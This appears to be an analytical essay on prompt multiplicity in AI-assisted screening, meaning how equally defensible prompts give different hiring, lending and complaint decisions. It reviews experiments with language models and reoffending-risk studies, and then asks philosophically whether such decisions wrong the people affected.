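The ceiling also holds when there are more than two possible decisions, such as the three remedies in Priest's study of consumer complaints, because two different answers still can't both be right. The exact equation no longer holds, because two prompts can give different wrong answers. If nobody knows the right answers, the employer can't calculate the ceiling, but it can still calculate every measure of disagreement.

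### What to report along with ambiguity

Adding prompts can raise ambiguity but never lower it, because a person who has received both an "advance" and a "reject" will still have received both after more prompts are added. With prompt A alone, ambiguity is zero. Adding B raises it to 20%, adding C raises it to 40%, and adding D leaves it at 40%. The discrepancy from the prompt in use can't fall either, because it is a maximum over the prompts, and adding prompts can't lower a maximum. Self-consistency and the conflict ratio can rise or fall.

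An ambiguity of 15% from three prompts may therefore indicate a worse situation than 30% from fifty. Any measured ambiguity is also a minimum, since nobody can test every defensible prompt. If a person's conflict ratio is zero, all reasonable prompts may agree about them, or the test may have missed the prompts that disagree. Frohnapfel and colleagues make the same point about models.

How much a test misses seems to depend more on how varied its models are than on how many there are. Marx and colleagues compared an exact search with a pool of 1,100 models that differed only in the strength of two standard penalties. On data about rearrests, the exact search gave an ambiguity of 44% and a discrepancy of 17%, while the pool gave 10% and 7%. Frohnapfel and colleagues also varied the training data and several settings. On a version of similar data, about 500 of their models gave an ambiguity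 of 48%, much closer to the 52% from a complete list of more than two million models.

In a test on artificial data in which half of the cases were unpredictable by design, 10,000 models trained on one fixed sample missed much of the conflict between predictions, whereas 200 trained on resampled data revealed most of it. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) similarly found that the sources of randomness that yielded the most models did not yield the highest ambiguity. None of these experiments involved prompts. If the pattern holds for prompts, ten that differ in framing, order and examples will reveal more conflict than a hundred that are nearly synonymous.

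Marx and colleagues could run an exact search because they used simple linear models. For each person, their software found the most accurate model that reversed that person's prediction, then checked whether it was within the tolerance. The same search over prompts would be worthless without limits on which prompts count. A prompt that ends with "advance applicant 8 in any case" reverses the decision on applicant 8 and adds at most one mistake, which lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points in a pool of 500 people. Writing such a prompt for every applicant would bring ambiguity to 100%. The requirement that defensible prompts use only permissible criteria rules these prompts out, but readers can check this only if they can see the prompts. A report of ambiguity should therefore include the full text of the prompts and an explanation of how the evaluators chose them.

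Evaluators should also state the tolerance and the performance from which they measured it. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026), for example, builds its set around a reference model with satisfactory performance, which need not be the best one. An employer that did the same with a mediocre prompt would let in even worse prompts and overstate the disagreement among good ones. Marx and colleagues plot both measures for every possible tolerance instead of relying on a single one. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, ambiguity reached about 50% but levelled off at moderate tolerances, so the exact choice made little difference beyond that point.

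Running each prompt only once can overstate ambiguity, because answers vary by chance. Suppose an applicant has a 95% probability of advancing under each of ten prompts, so the prompts are interchangeable. If the employer runs each prompt once, there is a 40% chance that at least one answer will differ from the others and the applicant will count as ambiguous. That chance rises with the number of prompts. One safeguard is to run a single prompt ten times, calculate ambiguity across those runs, and compare it with the ambiguity across ten prompts. Another measure, disagreement between random pairs of answers, averages 9.5% for this applicant regardless of the number of prompts.

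### Two studies of reoffending

Research on predicting reoffending gives some sense of scale, although it studied trained models and did not directly test prompts. Marx and colleagues examined eight datasets from three American sources, using linear models within one percentage point of the best. Ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. In the rearrest data with 44% ambiguity, discrepancy was 17%, far below the theoretical limit of about 66% implied by the best model's 32.7% error rate.

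Singh and Castillo studied RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. They built a dataset of about 17,500 releases and searched for simple scoring models whose error on the training data was within one percentage point of a starting model's. They also required that signs of rehabilitation never raise a person's risk score, and selected models with small differences in error rates between groups. The search produced 78 models, which they tested on 1,881 people released in 2019.

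Two of these models drawn at random agreed about a randomly chosen person 91% of the time. All 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people, so ambiguity was a little over 30%. A supplier that wanted to reassure its customers would quote the 91%, though both figures describe the same models and the same people. The 91% is still a good result, because two models drawn at random from 78 that are each wrong about 35% of people could agree as little as 54% of the time. The models agreed this often even though they gave quite different weights to the same facts about a person.

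The disagreements were concentrated among people near the cutoff. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier research which found that probabilities also varied most near the boundary between two predictions, and that this variation disproportionately affected minority groups.

The difference between the 30% and the 44% may come from how each study searched for models, so it does not show that the Catalan system is less affected by the choice of model. Marx and colleagues searched all linear models within the tolerance, while Singh and Castillo counted disagreements only within the pool their search had found. Singh and Castillo say they did not establish whether another acceptable model could reverse a given person's prediction. Their extra requirements may also have removed models that would have disagreed, which would be a real improvement. The figures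 alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

### What the numbers leave out

Ambiguity counts applicants 4, 5, 6 and 7 equally, but the choice of prompt can affect them differently. Applicants 4 and 5 are qualified and may lose an interview they should have had, while 6 and 7 are unqualified and may gain one. If the employer uses prompt A, 5 and 7 are the only rejected applicants who would have advanced under another prompt. Of these two, only 5 was wrongly assessed. An employer with reliable outcome data should report these groups separately.

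The choice of denominator can also make a large effect look small. Suppose a company has 10,000 applicants for 100 places, and two prompts each select 100 people, with 50 in common. Switching prompts changes only 1% of all decisions, but half of the successful applicants lose their places. When few people succeed, the share of successful applicants who would lose their place is a less misleading measure than the share of all decisions that would change.

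Overall figures can also hide differences between groups. In the data on violent rearrests, Marx and colleagues found an ambiguity of 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people. The usual single figure does not show this gap, but ambiguity can be calculated separately for each group.

The measures also don't reflect how much a decision matters. A changed decision counts the same whether the applicant has three other offers or has been out of work for a year, and whether the next stage is a ten-minute phone call or the job itself. The measures also leave out the reasons for a decision. If one prompt rejected applicant 9 for lacking Python and another for a short work history, every measure above would show perfect agreement. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi treat conflicting explanations as a separate form of multiplicity, because people may rely on the explanation to decide what to do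 next.

A model can give the same answer across prompts and still be wrong. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi describe a medical exam question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. When they shuffled the answer options, one version of the Llama 3 model changed its answer, while another consistently chose tetracycline, an antibiotic with known risks in pregnancy. The second model did better by every measure of consistency. They also found that most errors on a test of common misconceptions stayed the same whichever prompt they used.

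An employer could unintentionally improve these measures without making more accurate decisions. If it replaced B, C and D with three prompts that make exactly the same mistakes as A, ambiguity would fall from 40% to zero and self-consistency would rise to 100%, but accuracy would remain at 80%. Every prompt in the set would then reject Applicant 5, who is qualified.

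## How often decisions change in experiments

In experiments with language models, altering a detail that should not matter changed from under 3% to about 60% of answers. The range is wide partly because the experiments differ in what they count and what they alter. Some vary the organisation's prompt, and others vary what the applicant wrote.

### Steady accuracy, changing answers

The clearest evidence of prompt multiplicity comes from factual questions, not from decisions about applicants. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh and colleagues gave 16 open models eight sets of test questions. For Med-HALT, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, they kept the model and the questions the same and shuffled the answer options. The paper's main results cover the largest model from each of six families:

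| Model | Average accuracy | Standard deviation of accuracy across prompts | Questions whose answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 34.8% | 0.42 points | 60.5% |
| Bloom 7.1B | 28.5% | 0.62 points | 56.4% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 29.0% | 0.43 points | 52.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 28.2% | 0.39 points | 50.1% |
| OPT 30B | 28.3% | 0.42 points | 50.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 34.6% | 0.23 points | 31.0% |

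Accuracy barely moved, yet five of the six models changed their answers to at least half of the questions. Sampling noise can't explain the changes, because the researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to the text of each option and counted the most probable option as its answer, instead of having the model generate one.

These models were wrong about 70% of the time, though, and Ganesh and colleagues suggest they may have been guessing. No employer would use a screening tool that inaccurate, and at that error rate two prompts could disagree on every case. The models are also old and small by the standards of late 2026. The 50–60% figure is therefore weak evidence about how often decisions would change with a system that is right 90% of the time.

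Low accuracy only partly explains why answers change. Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct were about equally accurate, but Llama 2's answers changed on almost twice as many questions.

The rate also varied between tests. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the researchers shuffled the worked examples in the prompt, and answers changed for roughly 17% to 23% of questions. On Wiki-FACTOR, a test of facts from Wikipedia, the figure was around 40% for most models, but the researchers used machine-written paraphrases there and did not check that they kept the original meaning.

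They also let the model look up documents before answering. This reduced errors overall, but the search returned different documents for different wordings of a question, which added a new source of inconsistency. The same problem could arise at a firm whose system looks up the firm's policies before deciding a complaint.

### Changes in what the person wrote

Priest held the firm's prompt fixed and varied the writing style of real complaints from the public database of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each had to rewrite 1,000 complaints without changing the facts. The 36 styles covered every combination of two ages, three kinds of area, two levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status.

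GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini then each chose a remedy for every version it had written. A third system, Jev, scored both sets, returning a probability for each remedy instead of a written answer. Priest set Jev's cutoff so that Jev awarded money as often as the GPT model it was compared with.

| System | Versions awarded money | Pairs of versions with different monetary decisions | Complaints on which the 36 versions were not unanimous |
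|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Jev | 8.6% or 11.4% | 2.6–3.3% | 10.0–12.6% |

The pair figures look small because most complaints get no money in any style. With GPT-4o-mini, 3.8% of pairs contain one version that gets money and one that doesn't. But if one version of a complaint gets money, another version of the same complaint has about a 22% chance of getting none (half of 3.8%, divided by 8.6%). For GPT-5-mini, the chance is about 28%.

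GPT-4o-mini's decisions were not unanimous on 14.6% of complaints. On those complaints, two versions disagreed about 26% of the time on average, roughly what a split of 31 to 5 would produce. For most of them, the typical outcome was probably fairly clear, and a few wordings departed from it.

Differences between groups were much smaller. Complaints written in older, college-educated and higher-status styles received slightly more generous remedies, but the largest gap in the rate of monetary awards was only 0.47 percentage points, between education levels for GPT-4o-mini. Group gaps can be small even when individual decisions are unstable, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If a change of style wins money for ten complainants and loses it for ten others, the award rate stays the same even though twenty people get a different result.

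A system that ignored the complaints would also show small style gaps, so Priest tested whether the systems responded to facts by having GPT-4o-mini edit the facts in 200 complaints. One edit added a documented bank error with a financial loss, and another recast the problem as the customer's own mistake. The difference in remedies between these two edits was 49 times the largest style gap for GPT-4o-mini, 75 times for Jev and 387 times for GPT-5-mini. All three systems therefore responded to relevant facts. But the ratios compare the effect of changing facts with average differences between groups, so they don't show that individual decisions were stable, and GPT-5-mini had the least stable decisions despite having the highest ratio.

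Priest then divided up the variation in the probability of a monetary award that Jev gave to different versions of the same complaint:

| Source of variation | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| Which of the two models wrote the rewrite | 47% |
| The particular rewrite of a complaint in one style by one model | 39% |
| Order of the remedy options, and noise between runs | 12% |
| Style effects that appeared in both models' rewrites | 1.6% |

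The 39% mostly reflects paraphrasing, but it could include some style effects that appear with only one of the rewriting models. Even so, the social style that the rewrites were meant to convey seems to explain little, while incidental wording explains much more. This may be why rewriting every complaint into one standard style did not make individual decisions more stable. The breakdown applies only to Jev's probabilities, and Priest made no equivalent estimate for the GPT models.

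One of these sources, the order of the remedy options, is part of the firm's prompt. When Priest reversed the order, an average of 5.8 percentage points of Jev's probability moved from some remedies to others. Scoring the same text twice moved 2.1 points, and switching between two paraphrases in the same style moved 9.1. Hardly anyone would defend the order of a list as a policy, yet reversing it had nearly two-thirds the effect of rewording the whole complaint.

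The pair figures should be treated with caution for two reasons. First, some rewrites changed the facts. Two other language models checked all 36 versions of 40 complaints. One flagged a material change in 3.3% of rewrites and the other in 11.7%, and they seldom flagged the same ones. Removing the flagged rewrites lowered GPT-4o-mini's disagreement on those complaints only slightly, from 5.0% to 4.7%. Second, some of the disagreement is noise. When GPT-4o-mini decided identical texts again some days later, at a temperature of zero, 2.8% of its remedies changed. That figure includes changes between no action and non-monetary action, so it can't be subtracted directly from the 3.8%.

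Priest had no independent record of which complaints deserved money, so the results show that decisions depended on wording, but not which wording led to the right decisions.

The rates are far higher in Chen and Xiao (2026), *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*. They invented two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified candidates for each of 17 occupations, 102 in all. They wrote each candidate's résumé in five forms: the original bullet points, a wordier version, continuous paragraphs, AI-polished prose, and a version with errors like those software makes when extracting text from a file. An automatic check rejected versions that lost required facts or added skills.

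Six models scored each résumé separately for its occupation, and the researchers compared the scores of every two candidates for the same job. They then changed the presentation of both résumés in the same way and checked whether the result of the comparison changed. It changed in 28.5% of cases for Llama 3.2 3B, the most consistent model, and in 45.6% for Gemma 2 2B. Llama 3.1 8B was the best at recognising stronger candidates, scoring them higher in 78.1% of pairs, and 29.6% of its comparisons changed.

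Several features of the design push these rates up. Moving into or out of a tie counts as a change. The researchers made the candidates equally qualified in a fifth of the pairs, so a single point can decide the comparison. Chen and Xiao don't report rerunning the models on unchanged résumés, so some of the changes could be noise. All the models date from 2024 and have between 2 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), far fewer than the leading models of 2026.

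Stability did not indicate quality. A simple keyword-matching method changed only 4% of its comparisons but scored the stronger candidate higher in just 49% of pairs.

Chen and Xiao also varied the prompt by testing three models with and without the special markers that developers put around instructions when training chat models. Adding the markers raised Llama 3.1 8B's success with stronger candidates from 62.2% to 78.1%. This is prompt sensitivity rather than prompt multiplicity, because one format clearly works better.

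### Changes in what the organisation asks for

Roy and colleagues changed the question itself. Their first study used 210 synthetic résumés for 14 jobs in India, in fields including law and medicine. Each job had one résumé that met all the requirements, seven versions with one to three required qualifications removed, and seven with one to three preferred qualifications added. Four recent models with downloadable weights assessed the résumés in the six answer formats.

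The effect of missing qualifications varied greatly by answer format. After the researchers removed three required qualifications, the average score out of 100 fell in 13 of the 14 jobs for MiniMax-M3 and in all 14 for the other three models. With shortlist-or-reject answers, the shortlisting rate fell in 12 jobs for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 11 for GPT-OSS-120B, 5 for MiniMax-M3 and only 2 for Nemotron-3-Ultra. The checklist format was also unreliable. DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87% of the missing qualifications, but MiniMax-M3 only 26%.

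With two of the models, an employer could switch from verdicts to scores and keep most decisions the same by choosing the right cutoff. The best cutoff for Nemotron-3-Ultra reproduced the model's own shortlist-or-reject answers with a balanced accuracy of 98.7%, and the best for MiniMax-M3 reached 91.8%. (Balanced accuracy here is the average of the share of shortlistings and the share of rejections that the cutoff reproduces.) The best cutoffs for GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached only about 80% and 78%, so no cutoff could have kept those models' decisions the same.

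This comes closer than the résumé rewrites to showing how an employer's choices affect an applicant. But asking for a score is easier to defend than asking for a verdict, because scores responded better to qualifications.

The order of the résumés is a better example of an arbitrary choice. All four models picked the stronger of two candidates more often when that candidate's résumé came second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and both picked the stronger candidate less than half the time when that candidate's résumé came first. With four candidates, the strongest was most likely to win from the last position. Suppose one employer lists applicants alphabetically and another lists them in reverse alphabetical order. If names have nothing to do with ability, the two orders should lead to about equally accurate decisions over a large pool, but they would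 favour different people.

The qualification changes were not always clear to people either. Fifteen experts compared pairs of these résumés, and 79.6% of their 186 judgements agreed with the intended ranking. An employer could fairly point out that human reviewers would also have disagreed with each other.

For lending, the main evidence is *Accept or Deny?*, which tested ten open models on loan records from Ghana, Germany and the United States. The researchers used three wordings of the instructions for each country and presented the applicant's data in several formats, including a list, an HTML table, and a sentence beginning "A 32-year-old female is applying for a loan".

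The wording of the instructions had little effect on performance for the Ghanaian and American records but a much larger effect for the German ones. The data format also affected performance, but no format was best in every case. The ordinary-sentence format gave the best result for one Llama model on the Ghanaian data but did not help consistently elsewhere. Adding two to eight worked examples improved average performance, although in some formats it also widened the gap between men and women.

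The small effect of wording in two countries is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because without worked examples the models often approved or refused nearly everyone. A model that approves everyone gives the same decisions under every prompt. In the default data format, none of the ten models did better than logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The models were versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 and two small models trained on financial text, all old by late 2026.

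The researchers also tried to trace which parts of an application influenced the answers. In the American data, the loan's identification number often seemed to matter. They describe this part of the work as inconclusive, but it suggests that leaving the number in the text, which a lender could easily do without thinking, may affect the answer.

*Accept or Deny?* reports overall performance and differences between men and women, but not how many applicants received different answers under the three wordings.

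### Results from current models

Newer models seem less sensitive to wording on tasks with clear answers. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. Each model judged whether an AI-written answer to a hard exam question was correct, with the verified answer included in the prompt. The study compared a minimal prompt, a longer one with examples, and a very detailed one with a step-by-step procedure.

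Average accuracy was 96.5%. Changing only the level of detail in the prompt moved accuracy by 0.4 percentage points and changed 2.5% of verdicts, so prompt multiplicity does occur in current models, though at a low rate. Some of it may be noise, since changing only how much the models reasoned before answering changed 2.0% of verdicts, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The changes were much more common on difficult cases. On 47 of the 600 items, at least a tenth of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort disagreed with the rest, and on these items varying the level of detail changed 17.5% of verdicts. This higher rate is partly a result of selecting items for disagreement. The accuracy figures are also somewhat too high, because the researchers used the models' majority verdict as the right answer wherever at least 90% of the combinations agreed.

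The prompts also led to different kinds of mistake, although they were about equally accurate. The minimal prompt was much more lenient. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81.3% of the errors with that prompt, compared with 52.4% with the most detailed one.

Screening applicants probably involves more judgement than checking an answer against a key. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the models rate how toxic and how positive sentences were on a seven-point scale. People agreed less about toxicity than about positivity, and a single design choice moved a model's average rating by more than 0.2 points in 28% of cases for toxicity but only 3% for positivity. If the same pattern holds in screening, prompts should affect judgements such as whether an applicant is a good fit more than factual checks such as whether they have a licence.

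*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* provides the best evidence on approval decisions by current models. The researchers added past cases to the prompt and varied whether those cases were recorded as approved or denied. In one version of the test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved requests 52 percentage points more often when the past cases were labelled "approve" than when they were labelled "deny". Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also moved towards the recorded outcome. The researchers detected no such effect in Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Terra.

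The researchers had chosen requests on which a DeepSeek model's answers already varied between runs, so those 52 points are not a rate for ordinary requests. Claude Opus 5.5 showed no average effect, but its individual decisions may still have changed. In one comparison, "approve" labels raised its approval rate for 11 requests and lowered it for 20, though chance could account for some of these changes.

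Other research on current models has measured differences between groups. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five models applications that differed only in the applicant's name, and found that two rewordings of the instructions made no detectable difference to racial gaps in hiring. They did not report whether individual applicants' results changed. Candidates at the top of a list ranked about a tenth of a position higher. In Roy and colleagues' experiment, the last résumé had the advantage instead, so an employer would need to test its own model before correcting for order.

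Newer models are not always more consistent. In Priest's experiment, GPT-5-mini's decisions disagreed more often than those of the older GPT-4o-mini. Each model made decisions on its own rewrites, so differences between the rewrites could explain part of the gap, but Jev's decisions disagreed slightly less often on GPT-5-mini's rewrites than on GPT-4o-mini's.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The headline figures answer different questions:

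| Study | What changed | What counts as a different result | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganesh and colleagues | Order of the answer options | Any change in a medical answer across all the orders | 31–61% of questions |
| Chen and Xiao | Presentation of both résumés | A change in which candidate scores higher, including ties | 28.5–45.6% of comparisons |
| Priest | Style of the complaint | Money for one of two versions but not the other | 2.6–6.3% of pairs |
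| Vaugrante and Hagendorff | Level of detail in the prompt | A different verdict from two prompts | 2.5% of verdicts |

Two candidates can switch order without either hiring decision changing. Suppose one candidate scores 70 and another 69, and a new layout lowers the first score to 68. The comparison reverses, but with a cutoff of 60 both candidates still advance. A decision can also change without any comparison reversing. If a candidate's score falls from 62 to 58 while everyone else is far above or far below, the candidate loses the interview but the order stays the same. Chen and Xiao's 45.6% could therefore correspond to a much lower rate of changed decisions, but calculating that rate from their data would require a cutoff.

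The measured rate of change also rises with the number of versions compared. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, two levels of detail gave different verdicts on 2.5% of items, but 28.5% of items received a different verdict from at least one of the 60 combinations. In Priest's study, GPT-4o-mini's rate was 3.8% for two versions and 14.6% for all 36. Ganesh and colleagues' rates also count changes across all versions, so comparing them with the 2.5% exaggerates the contrast.

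Noise and ties can have an even larger effect. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) studied a language model that judged which of two AI systems had responded better to a request, and compared its usual instructions with seven alternatives. For 334 of 496 requests (67%), at least one alternative changed the outcome. But most changes were into or out of a tie, and rerunning the usual instructions also changed some outcomes. A new set of criteria reversed the winner 3.3 percentage points more often than rerunning did. Describing the task as coding assistance produced no clear increase in reversals.

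The mix of cases affects the rate each experiment finds, because decisions change most often near the cutoff. Chen and Xiao deliberately included borderline candidates, while most of the complaints in Priest's study were unlikely to lead to a payment.

### How close the experiments come to real decisions

An exact test of prompt multiplicity would compare equally accurate prompts on real applicants with known outcomes and count the people whose decisions changed. None of these experiments does all of this. Research on trained models has come closer. For example, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* examines prison releases in Catalonia.

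The résumé tests by Castleman and colleagues, described earlier, come fairly close to measuring how often hiring decisions change with the prompt. GPT-5 was wrong about 6% of unequal pairs under each of their three prompts, so any two prompts disagreed on at most about 12% of those pairs, and possibly on none. The published averages do not narrow this range, and the candidates were invented.

*Accept or Deny?* has the most suitable data, since its loan records describe real applicants and its instructions differ only in wording. Its prompts are about whether a person is likely to repay, which is what a lender needs to know. But according to the description of the Ghanaian data, the recorded outcome is whether the lender granted the loan. A prompt that scores well on those records may therefore only be reproducing the lender's decisions.

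The German records fit the question better because they classify each applicant as a good or bad credit risk. The researchers tested the models on a fifth of the 1,000 records, or about 200 people. That sample is too small to establish that the three wordings were equally accurate, but it is large enough to count how many applicants got different answers from them. This would only require comparing answers the models have already given.

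## Whether such a decision is morally arbitrary

If a lender compared its answers under three equivalent wordings, it would probably find some people who got the loan under one wording but not under another. Those it had turned down might well call the decision arbitrary. The lender could reply that the model received the same instructions with every application. Both may be right, because people use "arbitrary" for at least five different faults. An arbitrary decision can be:

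- random, like the toss of a coin;
- unsupported by reasons;
- inconsistent, so that like cases get different treatment;
- based on irrelevant features, such as a surname;
- an exercise of power by someone who does not have to answer for it.

### Which meanings fit the choice of a prompt

Decisions made with a fixed prompt are not random, because the same résumé gets the same answer each time the employer runs it, apart from sampling noise. The difference may matter little to someone who applies only once. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that for a person who is assessed by a model only once, using one fixed model is mathematically no different from picking the outcome at random. The difference starts to matter when someone applies again, because a rejected résumé might be accepted in a new random draw,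 but the fixed prompt will reject it for every similar vacancy.

A fixed prompt is also consistent in the plainest sense, because it gives two identical files the same result, unless it ranks applicants against each other, in which case the order of the files can separate them. But "like cases" can also mean people who are equally qualified. In the earlier example of ten applicants and four prompts, applicants 4 and 5 were both qualified, but prompt A advanced 4 but not 5, and prompt B advanced 5 but not 4. Every imperfect test, including a written exam, treats some equally qualified people differently, so this is a weak complaint against prompts in particular.

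The objection that these decisions judge people on irrelevant features mostly fails too. The order of the criteria in a prompt is irrelevant to whether someone can do the job, but it is a feature of the prompt, not the applicant. The model may have based its decision only on the applicant's skills and work history under either order. The objection would be fair if a prompt's wording made the model respond to something like a loan's identification number, which seemed to influence some answers in *Accept or Deny?*.

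According to the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott's *Arbitrariness* (2014), an arbitrary decision is one "not distinguished, by reasons in favour of it, from an unreasoned choice". The choice between defensible prompts fits this description almost by definition. It is much less clear that having no reason for choosing the prompt means having no reason for the decision about a person.

Whether the choice is an exercise of unaccountable power depends more on the organisation than on the prompt. It matters who can change the prompt, whether anyone records the changes, and whether an applicant who asks gets an answer. Endicott allows that "because I said so" may be all the justification a parent has to give, but few people would accept it from a lender.

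### The argument that the applicant has been wronged

The case for a rejected applicant can be set out in four premises:

1. Another defensible prompt would have accepted this person.
2. No relevant reason favours the prompt that the organisation used.
3. A decision that depends on a choice made without reasons is arbitrary.
4. An arbitrary consequential decision wrongs the person.

If all four are true, the rejection wronged the applicant. Anyone who thinks it did not has to say which premise is false.

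Premise 1 is a factual claim, and for most people it is false. In the example, if the employer uses prompt A, it holds only for applicants 5 and 7. Even when the premise is true, it may matter little. If 99 of 100 defensible prompts reject someone, the employer has fairly good evidence for the rejection, and the hundredth prompt looks like a fluke. The premise matters most when the prompts split about evenly.

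It also assumes that the model's answer to the prompt determines the outcome. Lee and colleagues use "algorithmic sensitivity" to mean how much arbitrary modelling choices affect people's final decisions. They found little of it in their admissions experiment, so a student rejected there could not truthfully say that the other model would have got them in. An applicant rejected by an automatic cutoff can truthfully say that another model would have got them to the next round, but not that it would have got them the job.

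### Breaking a tie between prompts

The obvious reply to premise 2 is that the employer had to use some prompt. Government agencies sometimes have no direct reason to choose one option over another but do have good reason to choose something. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule calls the result "rational arbitrariness" in *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law*. In such conditions, even flipping a coin can be a rational way to decide. Vermeule is writing about agencies that can't attach probabilities to the outcomes, but the same reasoning applies to an employer who has a vacancy to fill and two equally accurate prompts.

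This reply does not refute premise 2, because a reason to pick some prompt is not a reason to pick prompt A in particular. But it does suggest that the premise may be harmless, since people break ties without reasons all the time and nobody minds.

The philosopher John Broome has a theory of why it seems fair to toss a coin between two equally good candidates for one post. Christian Piller sets out and defends this theory in *Treating Broome Fairly*. Broome calls a reason to give someone a good a "claim" when it is a duty owed to that person, and holds that fairness requires equal treatment of equal claims. Piller explains that with one post and two equal claims, the only perfectly fair course is to leave the post empty, which would usually be a waste. A lottery is second best, since one candidate still gets the job and the other gets nothing, but it is fairer than simply giving the job to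 one of them because both have the same chance.

Choosing between prompts A and B is a bit like this coin toss, because it settles which of two equally qualified people, applicants 4 and 5, goes through. (Applicant 5 can also complain that applicant 6 advanced without being qualified, but that complaint is about a mistake, and applicant 4 could make it too under B.) However, an employer that tosses a coin knows there is a tie and gives both people a chance. An employer that copied its prompt from a template didn't know about the tie and didn't give both a chance. Applicant 5 had a chance only in the sense that nobody knew the result beforehand, and will fail again next month. On Broome's view, this is closer to handing applicant 4 the job than to tossing a coin.

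An organisation has to break ties somehow, but it can do so knowingly and consider other methods. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* suggests that where disagreements cluster near the cutoff, an institution could resolve them in the person's favour, if that fits its existing principles. A parole board or a lender could do this, but an employer with 100 places could not do it for everyone. Meyer and colleagues dropped the same option for airline seat upgrades in their survey because first-class seats are limited.

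*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) puts the burden of producing the reason on the organisation. It proves that disagreement among models sets a minimum for the probability that a decision is open to challenge on its evidence, unless the decision maker has good reason to think the chosen model is superior. An organisation choosing within a defensible set has no such reason.

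### Reasons for the policy and reasons for the outcome

Most defenders of a fixed prompt would dispute premise 3. There can be good reasons for a rule even when none of them singles out the particular people who lose by it. For example, a pass mark of 60 does not need a separate justification for each person who scores 59.

Endicott discusses a case that helps the defenders. In 2008 the Indian government gave out mobile phone spectrum on a first come, first served basis at cheap 2001 prices, to encourage companies to bring coverage to rural areas. India's Supreme Court held that this was arbitrary. There were signs of corruption, which would have been sufficient grounds for the ruling, but the judges relied instead on the claim that an auction would have served the public better. Endicott objects that a decision does not become arbitrary because another would have been better. A company's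 place in the queue did not reflect its quality, but the queue had a purpose. His objection applies even more strongly when the alternative is only equally good.

The employer can reply that prompt A's 80% accuracy is a good reason to use it, and that nobody needs to give applicant 5 a second reason. This reply is strong, but simple arithmetic weakens it.

Suppose two prompts give yes/no decisions and are equally accurate. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in accuracy would have to come from the cases where they disagree. Exactly one prompt is right in each of those cases, so equal accuracy means each is right in half of them. In the example, A and B agree about eight applicants and are right about seven of them, or 87.5%. They disagree about two, and each is right about one.

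A's accuracy of 80% is therefore an average of two very different figures. It gives the employer good reason to trust A when A and B agree about an applicant. But for the disputed applicants taken together, following A is exactly as accurate as tossing a coin, so the employer's reason for the policy does not apply to the people who are complaining.

An employer might answer, sometimes correctly, that when few applicants are qualified, a disputed applicant probably isn't either, so rejection is more likely to be right. Suppose 20 of 100 disputed applicants are qualified, and A advances 50 and rejects 50, with 10 qualified people in each group. A is right about 40 of its rejections but only 10 of its acceptances, which again makes 50 out of 100. The low share of qualified people is a reason for the rejections, but it counts just as much against the disputed applicants whom A advanced, so an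 employer that relies on it should reject all 100.

This depends on knowing which cases are in dispute. Until the employer runs a second prompt, A's overall accuracy is its best evidence about everybody, so acting on it is reasonable. After that, acting on it is no longer reasonable, at least for the disputed group. Premise 3 therefore seems too strong. A decision that depends on an unreasoned choice is troublingly arbitrary if the organisation knows, or could easily find out, that its general reason gives no support in this case.

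Even then, the fault may be common. Judges often have to choose between values that have no common measure, and Grant (2017), in *The Ideals of the Rule of Law*, accepts that choices that reason leaves open in this way are partly arbitrary. Grant separates a "rule of authority" from a "rule of reason" and argues that this arbitrariness has different implications for each ideal. Similarly, an employer that weighs experience against education can defend its right to decide without claiming that reason required its answer. It would sound odd, though, to use the same right to defend the order of a list.

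### What an applicant can claim

Even if the decision about applicant 5 was arbitrary in that sense, it may not have wronged anyone, because nobody has a right to the job. The employer could have hired a cousin or cancelled the vacancy. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical predictions, cites the philosophers Creel and Hellman for the view that an isolated arbitrary decision is not wrong in itself unless some other right makes arbitrariness matter. In medicine, one such right might be informed consent, since patients can hardly give meaningful consent to a decision whose grounds differ between equally valid models. The study leaves open whether patients have a right to consistent treatment as such.

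Broome's theory offers a partial answer for the applicant. In this theory, whoever distributes a good should satisfy people's claims to it, and should do so in proportion to the claims' strength, but fairness concerns only the proportion. A person who gets nothing can therefore be treated perfectly fairly if others with equal claims also get nothing, as when a vacancy is cancelled. Hiring one of two people with equal claims is not perfectly fair to the other, even though neither had a right to the job.

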